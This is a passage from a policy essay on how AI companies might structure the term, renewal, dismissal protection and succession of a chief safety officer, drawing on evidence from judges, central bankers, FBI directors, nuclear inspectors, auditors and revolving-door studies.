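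But the officer's next job also matters most in the final year. The officer may be talking to possible employers while deciding on a model, and one of those employers may want the model released or want it to fail. The officer should have to tell the independent directors about these talks, and a deputy should take over decisions that affect a possible employer. Most people would dislike reporting their job search to the board, but officials in many public offices have to do something similar.

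A ban on later jobs at any AI company goes further. The officer loses the $4 million job whether or not they refuse a model, so the last term in the example becomes zero. A one-year ban would do much less, since other companies would still remember the refusal a year later. Oldham's proposed five-year ban would probably be long enough, but it would also end the industry career of many people who accepted it. Good candidates would want a lot of money in return, and some would turn the job down whatever it paid.

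California law voids most agreements that prevent people from working for a competitor, and Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco. A contract is therefore unlikely to keep an officer out of the industry, although legislation could. A company could more easily restrict itself, by promising in its charter never to hire a former safety officer in another role or pay them as a consultant. This would rule out the reward the chief executive controls most directly and leave the officer free to work for anyone else.

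### Succession

The chief executive knows years in advance when a fixed term will end, and can prepare a friendly candidate. The independent directors should start their own search perhaps nine months before the term ends, and name the successor three months before it ends. The two officers could then work together for those three months, which would help the new one learn the job faster. Only the departing officer should have sign-off authority until the last day, because otherwise managers could go to whichever officer was more lenient.

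Promoting the deputy would save time, but a deputy who hopes for promotion, like an officer who hopes for renewal, may avoid annoying the chief executive for years to improve their chances. The deputy has less reason to do this if the independent directors make the appointment and the chief executive has no veto. The directors could also rule out the deputy from the start, but they would then lose a well-informed candidate.

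The departing officer should leave a written list of unsolved problems. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the term "review debt" for important questions about one generation of models that are still open when a company starts on the next. A new officer who doesn't know these questions are open might treat them as settled. If the directors get the same list, they can ask six months later what happened to each item.

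### Four cases

The arrangements differ most when somebody refuses to approve a launch, and hardly at all in some other situations.

| Case | Open-ended, at will | Renewable, at will | Non-renewable, at will | Non-renewable, for cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused launch | The chief executive can replace the officer | A hint about renewal may be enough | The chief executive has to dismiss the officer openly | The refusal stands unless the directors overrule it |
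| Merged department | No protection | No protection | No protection, and the vacancy is a good moment to merge | The officer stays, but may have no staff |
| Captured officer | Stays as long as the chief executive likes | Leaves only if the directors decide on renewal | Leaves at the end of the term | Leaves at the end of the term, and hardly ever sooner |
| Rival's sudden release | Strong pressure to approve | Strongest pressure to approve | Somewhat less pressure | Least personal pressure, but the same worry about falling behind |

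Suppose the officer refuses to approve a model three weeks before its release date, with two years of the term left. On a renewable term, the chief executive might only need to mention that the directors will soon discuss the officer's future, a remark that sounds harmless and leaves no record. On a non-renewable term, that remark would carry no threat, so the chief executive would have to argue with the officer, dismiss them or give way. If dismissal requires a cause, a chief executive who won't give way can only argue or ask the directors to overrule the refusal in writing. This case supports the proposal best, and most of the improvement over a non-renewable term with dismissal at will comes from the rule on removal.

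A company could shrink the safety officer's post without dismissing the officer or refusing a second term, for example by moving the officer's analysts into a larger department under the head of research. Rules on dismissal and renewal would not prevent this. A fixed term may even make such a merger easier, because a post is easiest to abolish or shrink when nobody holds it, and a fixed term guarantees that the post will at some point be vacant. Any rule that the independent directors must approve changes to the post should therefore apply during a vacancy too.

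After two years in the post, a safety officer might come to see everything as the chief executive does and approve every model. The chief executive would have no reason to remove the officer, who could stay for decades in an open-ended post. A renewable term is the best arrangement in this case if the independent directors decide on renewal, because they can replace the officer when the term ends without having to prove anything. It doesn't help if the chief executive decides. Under a five-year non-renewable term with removal only for cause, the company would have to wait three more years to replace the officer, because agreeing with the chief executive isn't misconduct.

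Oldham's list of causes for removing a commissioner includes bias in favour of the companies they regulate. A company could copy this rule, but bias is hard to prove, and an officer who approved ten safe models would look the same as one who had stopped checking. Other people inside the company could help the directors tell the difference. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends internal auditors who report to a committee of the board, but notes that these auditors may lack technical expertise. Anthropic asks for feedback on its risk assessments but has no standing committee to advise management on them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave it 10% for this.

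Suppose a competitor releases a comparable model on Monday and the chief executive wants to respond by Friday, but the safety officer needs three more weeks to finish the evaluations. Job security helps the officer ask for that time, but it doesn't weaken the most persuasive argument against waiting, which is that a less careful company is now ahead. The officer may sincerely believe this, or the directors may believe it and overrule the officer's refusal.

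The release could also change what Anthropic's policy requires. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model only while it believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's release could end that promise the same day. Another promise would replace it if Anthropic had strong evidence that all its competitors with such models could make a strong argument that they had contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic would then have to match their precautions, and delay until it could. But outsiders seldom know enough about a rival's safeguards to have such evidence within a few days of a release. For a time neither promise might apply, and the officer would have to rely on their own judgement while everyone around them was in a hurry.

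A decision made earlier might solve this problem, though a longer or more secure term can't. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such a decision to a stock exchange's rule that suspends trading when prices fall by a preset amount, so that nobody has to decide during a panic. The officer and the directors could likewise agree in a quiet month which evaluations the company must finish before any release, whatever its competitors do. On Friday the officer would then only have to point out that three were unfinished.

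## What happened in offices that have fixed terms

Courts, central banks and audit firms have used fixed terms for decades, and a few changed their rules abruptly enough for researchers to compare behaviour before and after. Most of the people involved were public officials with no shares in the body they judged, so their experience applies only partly to a safety officer.

| Office | Term | Second term | Who can remove early |
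|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, European Court of Human Rights | Nine years | No | Two-thirds of the other judges |
| Trial judge, Pennsylvania | Ten years | Yes, if voters agree | A disciplinary court, or the legislature by impeachment |
| Executive board member, European Central Bank | Eight years | No | The EU's Court of Justice |
| Governor, US Federal Reserve | 14 years | Not after a full term | The president, for cause |
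| Commissioner, US Federal Trade Commission | Seven years | Yes | The president, at will since June 2026 |
| Director, FBI | Ten years | No | The president, at will |
| Data protection officer, EU institution | Three to five years | Yes | The institution, with the supervisor's consent |
| Resident inspector, US nuclear plant | Up to seven years at one site | Not at that site | The regulator that employs them |
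| Audit firm, Italian listed company | Nine years | Not without a break | The shareholders, for good reason |

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the member states of the Council of Europe. Each state nominates three candidates for its seat, and the Council's Parliamentary Assembly elects one. The elected judge then sits on cases against that state.

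Until June 2010, a judge served six years and could serve again only if their own government renominated them. A reform then gave judges a single nine-year term, and it applied at once to those already on the court.

When people with single terms act more independently, it may be because they have nothing to gain from pleasing whoever appointed them, or because such posts attract a different sort of person. The Strasbourg reform helps separate these explanations because many of the same judges served under both rules. They favoured their own states significantly less once reappointment had become impossible. Molbæk-Steensig (2023) also studied the change and found that more of the judges' opinions criticised the state that had appointed them and fewer defended it.

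Dissents from before the reform support the same conclusion, but less strongly. They contain some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government, and better evidence that judges followed their own views about how far a court should defer to governments. Who held the post therefore seems to have mattered more than their career incentives.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe acknowledged in *Reinforcement of the independence of the European Court of Human Rights* (2014) that the single term may not have removed all of the states' leverage over judges. A judge who joins the court at 45 has to find other work at 54. Stiansen pointed out in *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights* that a government can reward a loyal judge with a different job.

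This is fairly good evidence that a bar on renewal removes a motive to please. The judges resembled a safety officer in one important way, since each judge's government both wanted a particular decision and controlled the second term. But no government could dismiss its judge, even before the 2010 reform, so a bar on renewal would probably have less effect at a company where the chief executive can dismiss the officer at will. An officer who held shares would also have a financial stake in the decision, which the judges did not.

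### American judges before a vote

Trial judges in Pennsylvania serve ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote on whether to keep them. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, examined 22,095 sentences from the 1990s for aggravated assault, rape and robbery. The median sentence was about a year. After adjusting for the crime, the defendant, the sentencing guidelines and the individual judge, they found that a judge's sentences were roughly three months longer just before a vote than just after one. Across all the cases, they attribute at least 1,818 to 2,705 years of extra imprisonment to the approaching votes.

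Judges rarely lose these votes, but the prospect of losing still changed their decisions. A company therefore shouldn't assume that its safety officer regards reappointment as a formality, even if the company does.

Huber and Gordon explain why sentences only got longer. Voters hear about a convict who attacks somebody after a judge releases him early, but they seldom hear about one who stayed in prison too long. Judges who want to keep their jobs therefore lean towards severity, whatever their own views. Huber and Gordon estimated that even the judge their model ranked as the harshest lengthened sentences by about two and a half months.

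Similarly, a chief executive notices the same day when a safety officer refuses a launch, but it may take years for anyone to discover that the officer wrongly called a risk moderate. An officer hoping for a second term would therefore probably lean towards approval.

Some of the change in Pennsylvania may have come from experience, because judges near the end of a term have also served longer. When Huber and Gordon controlled for this, the effect fell to between 1.5 and 2.4 months but remained statistically significant.

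Berdejo and Yuchtman (2012) found something similar in Washington State, where sentences for serious offences grew by around 10% over a judge's electoral cycle. But Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, collected data from ten states and saw clear cycles only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, which earlier researchers had already studied. Only North Carolina's result was statistically significant under both of their main methods of calculating the margin of error. In Georgia and Minnesota, the data were good enough to rule out an effect as large as Pennsylvania's. The cycles tended to appear in states where judges more often faced challengers and attracted more campaign donors.

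Virginia is the most relevant of the ten states to a company, because its legislature, rather than its voters, decides whether to reappoint judges. Sentences there were shorter as reappointment approached, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that renewable terms don't always distort decisions. However, Virginia's legislators reappoint nearly every judge and have no strong interest in the length of most sentences.

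The American results suggest that renewal matters most when the people deciding on it clearly prefer one outcome and might refuse. Both conditions would hold at a company where the chief executive decides, because chief executives have a very strong interest in most launches, but they might not hold if independent directors decided. The safety officer would also lack a judge's public standing, and might own shares that created the same incentive as the hope of renewal.

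### Central banks

Central banks often combine long terms with strong protection against removal. At the European Central Bank, which sets interest rates for the euro area, the six members of the executive board each serve a single eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member early, for serious misconduct or for no longer meeting the conditions for the job.

A government can still ask an official with a fixed term to resign. When Mario Draghi became president of the European Central Bank in November 2011, the board had two Italian members and no French one, and France wanted a seat. Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, publicly urged the other Italian, Lorenzo Bini Smaghi, to resign, although his term ran until 2013. Bini Smaghi resisted for months, then left at the end of the year for a fellowship at Harvard. The rules gave him time and a strong bargaining position,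 but they couldn't stop people from pressuring him until he agreed to go. A safety officer who sees the chief executive every day would be easier to pressure into resigning.

The governors of the euro area's national central banks have terms of at least five years, renewable in some countries, and similar protection against dismissal. In February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption bureau arrested the country's central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, on suspicion of taking a bribe, then released him but barred him from doing his job. Rimšēvičs and the ECB both went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2019 that the ban amounted to removal from office, even though nobody had formally dismissed him. The court annulled the ban because Latvia had not produced enough evidence of serious misconduct.

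A Latvian court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery in 2023, though he denied the charge. Strong protection can therefore keep someone in office who is later convicted of corruption. The conviction doesn't make the 2019 ruling wrong, because the judges could only assess what Latvia had submitted.

An AI company that can suspend its safety officer could get around a rule on dismissal in the same way. To prevent this, the officer's contract could follow the Court of Justice's answer and include a sentence treating any suspension of sign-off authority as a removal. The case took about a year, far longer than a company can delay most launches, so the contract would also need an arbitrator who could decide within days.

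Economists have also used turnover among governors to measure central banks' actual independence. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, compared 72 countries. Iceland changed its governor about once every thirty years, and Argentina about once a year. Stronger legal independence went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were a better indicator of high inflation.

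However, a government may dismiss a central bank governor because inflation is already high. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan, in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?* (2008), used data from 137 countries and found that high inflation raises the chance that a governor is replaced. Once they accounted for this, turnover no longer predicted inflation. They concluded that turnover may be a poor measure of central bank independence.

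Turnover would be a worse measure of job security for safety officers at AI companies than for officials with fixed terms, because AI companies have had very few safety officers. Anthropic has had one known change of officer, which is almost no evidence of whether the post is secure. Knowing what decisions an officer was about to make when they left would be more informative.

### Lisa Cook and Rebecca Slaughter

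On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in the cases of two officials whom President Trump had tried to dismiss before their terms ended. A statute protected each of them from removal without cause. Rebecca Slaughter lost her case, and Lisa Cook has kept her job for now.

Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only "for inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). Trump removed Slaughter and a colleague, Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of these grounds against Slaughter.

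The court held by six to three that the restriction was unconstitutional. It reasoned that the commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The president must therefore be free, in the court's view, to dismiss the people who exercise it. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent, and the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar agencies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

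The ruling affects a safety officer only indirectly, because it does not limit what a company can promise its own staff. Congress can probably no longer protect an AI regulator's commissioners from dismissal by the president if the regulator issues binding rules, decides cases or sues companies. A president who wanted a model released could dismiss commissioners who objected, so a safety officer could rely less on such a regulator for support. The ruling concerns the federal president's powers, so it does not cover a state commission like the one Oldham proposed.

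Congress still has weaker tools. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members, or more than a simple majority, before an agency can act. A company could use the first idea by making approvals invalid while the safety officer's post is empty, so that the chief executive would gain nothing quickly by dismissing the officer.

Cook is a governor of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and hers runs until 2038. In August 2025 Trump announced that he was dismissing her because she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements before she joined the bank. She denies the allegation. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the bank's 111-year history. A court ordered that she stay in office while she challenged her dismissal.

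The judges upheld the governors' protection because of the long American tradition of independent central banking. They also decided, by five to four, that Cook was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. They did not decide whether the mortgage allegations would be sufficient cause to remove her.

The Supreme Court gave some guidance on what "cause" means in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), according to the syllabus. It depends at least partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the Federal Reserve governor's work. The main question is whether the official is really unfit or the president wants a "more congenial" replacement. The court added that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know it, and this would affect their votes. The case for giving a safety officer a secure term rests on the same worry.

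The White House set up a committee of Trump's chief economic adviser and two Trump appointees to consider the allegations. Cook's lawyer called it a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). Cook does not plan to attend the committee's hearing, set for 14 December, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026).

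Cook's case shows how much protection can depend on procedure. More than fifteen months after the attempt to dismiss her, she can still vote on interest rates, though no court has yet found that she did nothing wrong. A company could give its safety officer similar rights to receive notice, see the evidence and reply. It should also name an independent person to hear the case, to avoid an argument like the one about the White House committee.

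But an American court would be much less likely to keep a company employee in the job during a lawsuit, so the contract would have to say that the officer keeps sign-off authority until the hearing ends. The officer would also lack some of Cook's other advantages. Cook could appeal to two centuries of history, and investors around the world care whether the Federal Reserve is independent. Few people outside the industry would notice if a safety officer were removed over a claim about an old mortgage form.

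### The FBI's ten-year term

FBI directors serve a single ten-year term, but the US president can dismiss them at any time. This combination is described in the previous section as non-renewable and at will. Congress introduced the term in 1976, after J. Edgar Hoover had run the bureau and its predecessor for 48 years, so it was meant to limit the director's power as well as to put some distance between the director and the president.

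Presidents appointed six FBI directors between 1978 and 2017, and only Robert Mueller served ten years. The law barred him from staying longer, but both parties wanted to keep him, so Congress changed it to let him serve two more years. A company with a popular safety officer would also be tempted to extend the officer's term.

Some of the other five left for their own reasons. William Webster, for instance, left after nine years when the president asked him to run the CIA. That was a promotion, and it shows that a government can offer a director an attractive job even when it can't offer a second term.

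In May 2017, President Trump dismissed FBI director James Comey, who was less than four years into a ten-year term. The FBI was then investigating possible links between Russia and Trump's election campaign. The White House at first cited Comey's handling of an inquiry into Hillary Clinton's emails. Two days later, Trump said in a television interview that he had been thinking about the Russia investigation when he decided to dismiss Comey. Eight days after the dismissal, the Justice Department appointed Robert Mueller as special counsel to take over the investigation.

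The fixed term didn't prevent Comey's dismissal, but the dismissal was public and did the president a lot of harm. This gives some support to the claim that a bar on renewal makes an executive act openly. A safety officer could expect less help, because no outside official would step in to continue the evaluation.

Christopher Wray, Comey's successor, left with even less of a struggle. In November 2024, President-elect Trump announced that he would nominate Kash Patel as director, although Wray had more than two and a half years left in his term. Wray resigned before the inauguration, so nobody had to dismiss him or give a reason. An AI company's chief executive could remove a safety officer the same way, by telling colleagues who the next one will be.

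### Officers and inspectors inside organisations

The data protection officers of EU institutions resemble a safety officer more closely than judges or central bankers do, because they work inside the organisation they check. A 2001 regulation gave them terms of two to five years and limited them to ten years in total. Its replacement in December 2018 raised the minimum term to three years and dropped the ten-year limit. An institution can dismiss its officer only if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the role and the European Data Protection Supervisor agrees.

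The protection doesn't cover the end of a term. An institution can let a term run out without anyone's consent, so it has to wait at most five years to replace an officer it dislikes. Barring renewal would close this gap, because officers would have no hope of another term, but institutions would also lose their good officers. Lawmakers evidently thought experienced officers were worth keeping. Nobody seems to have measured whether officers became more or less independent after the change.

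Most of these officers are permanent EU officials who can move to another job in the same institution at much the same pay. They lose far less when they are removed from the role than a safety officer with unvested shares would lose if dismissed from an AI company. The case is therefore useful mainly as a model for drafting.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally moves resident inspectors to another nuclear plant after seven years at most. They work at the plant every day, and the commission worries that they will come to see things as the plant's staff do. The limit addresses the problem of the captured officer, which job security makes worse.

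Moving does little harm to an inspector's career, because the inspector keeps the same employer, salary and pension and does not need to look for work at the plant. The NRC also restricts its staff's ownership of shares in the companies they regulate. A safety officer who reached the end of a single term would usually have none of these advantages.

One AI company can't copy this arrangement on its own, because it has nowhere else to send its officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that several companies could pay into a common fund that employs their supervisors. A supervisor might then spend five years at Anthropic and the next five at OpenAI. The companies would worry that supervisors might carry secrets to competitors. Rotation also would not guarantee good inspection, since the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had resident inspectors during the years when acid was eating through the reactor's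 lid.

### Auditors in Italy

Auditors, like safety officers, judge the company that pays them. Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firm periodically since 1975. For much of that time, a company appointed a firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice, but had to choose another firm after nine years.

In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2016), Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta compared audit firms' earlier three-year periods with a company, when they could hope to be reappointed, with the last one, when they could not. They found that auditors were more conservative in the last period, as the argument for a single term predicts. However, the auditors also knew the company better by then, and it is hard to separate the two explanations.

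Changing auditors has drawbacks, which Cameran, Francis and colleagues measured in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015). The outgoing firm charged about 7% more than normal in its final year but showed no sign of working less carefully. The incoming firm charged about 16% less than normal in its first year while working about 17% more hours, and later raised its fees. By their measures, the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

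If safety officers also needed three years to become fully effective, a five-year term would be a poor choice. Managers might ignore the officer for the last three months, as in the earlier illustration, leaving the officer fully effective for only a year and nine months. A new officer would probably learn faster than a new audit firm, because the officer works full time at one company and inherits a team that already knows it. But the Italian result is a reason to be cautious about assuming that nine months is enough, and to prefer a longer term if the directors can't keep the team together.

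Under American law, a listed company can keep the same audit firm indefinitely, but the partner who leads the audit must change after five years. The new partner inherits the firm's records and most of its staff. This arrangement would also suit a safety officer, whom an AI company could replace while keeping the analysts.

Rotation can also fail because a company follows the rule only in form. Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, replaced Grant Thornton as its main auditor in 1999, as the law required. But Grant Thornton's Italian firm kept auditing some of the group's subsidiaries, including one in the Cayman Islands that claimed to hold almost €4 billion in a bank account that didn't exist. Parmalat collapsed in December 2003. An AI company would be doing something similar if it let a safety officer whose term had ended keep a say over some models as a consultant.

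Losing one client is only a setback for an audit firm, which has many others, but a safety officer has only one employer. The hope of renewal might therefore influence an officer more than it influenced the Italian auditors, and making the term non-renewable might have a larger effect.

### Whether officials favour future employers

When officeholders cannot be reappointed, their next job matters more to them, and the evidence on how people behave when they expect to change jobs is mixed. The best-known American study is of lawyers who bring cases for the SEC. Many of them later join private law firms that defend companies against the SEC, which could give them a reason to be lenient while they are at the SEC.

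DeHaan and colleagues, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), followed the careers of 336 of these lawyers across 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. They measured toughness by how much of investors' losses the SEC recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. On the whole, lawyers who later joined such firms had been tougher than the others, probably because law firms want to hire people who have shown that they can win. However, there were some signs of leniency among lawyers in the Washington office.

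Credit analysts and patent examiners have also favoured the firms that later hired them. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. Before they moved, these analysts rated their future employers more favourably than other agencies did. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later employed them.

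The difference may come from what the future employer gains. A law firm that hires a former SEC lawyer benefits from the lawyer's skill and may not mind having lost to the lawyer once. But a company that wants a better credit rating benefits directly from the analyst's leniency. Credit analysts are also the closest of the three to a safety officer, because they are private employees whose judgement can affect a company's value.

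A safety officer's incentives depend on who might hire them next. The officer's own company and its investors gain from a lenient decision, which is a reason to ban officers from taking jobs with them later. A rival gains from a refusal, but might not want to employ the person who made it. Insurers, regulators and testing organisations have more reason to value an officer with a record of finding problems. If enough of them were hiring, an officer in the final year of a term might try to impress them by being thorough.
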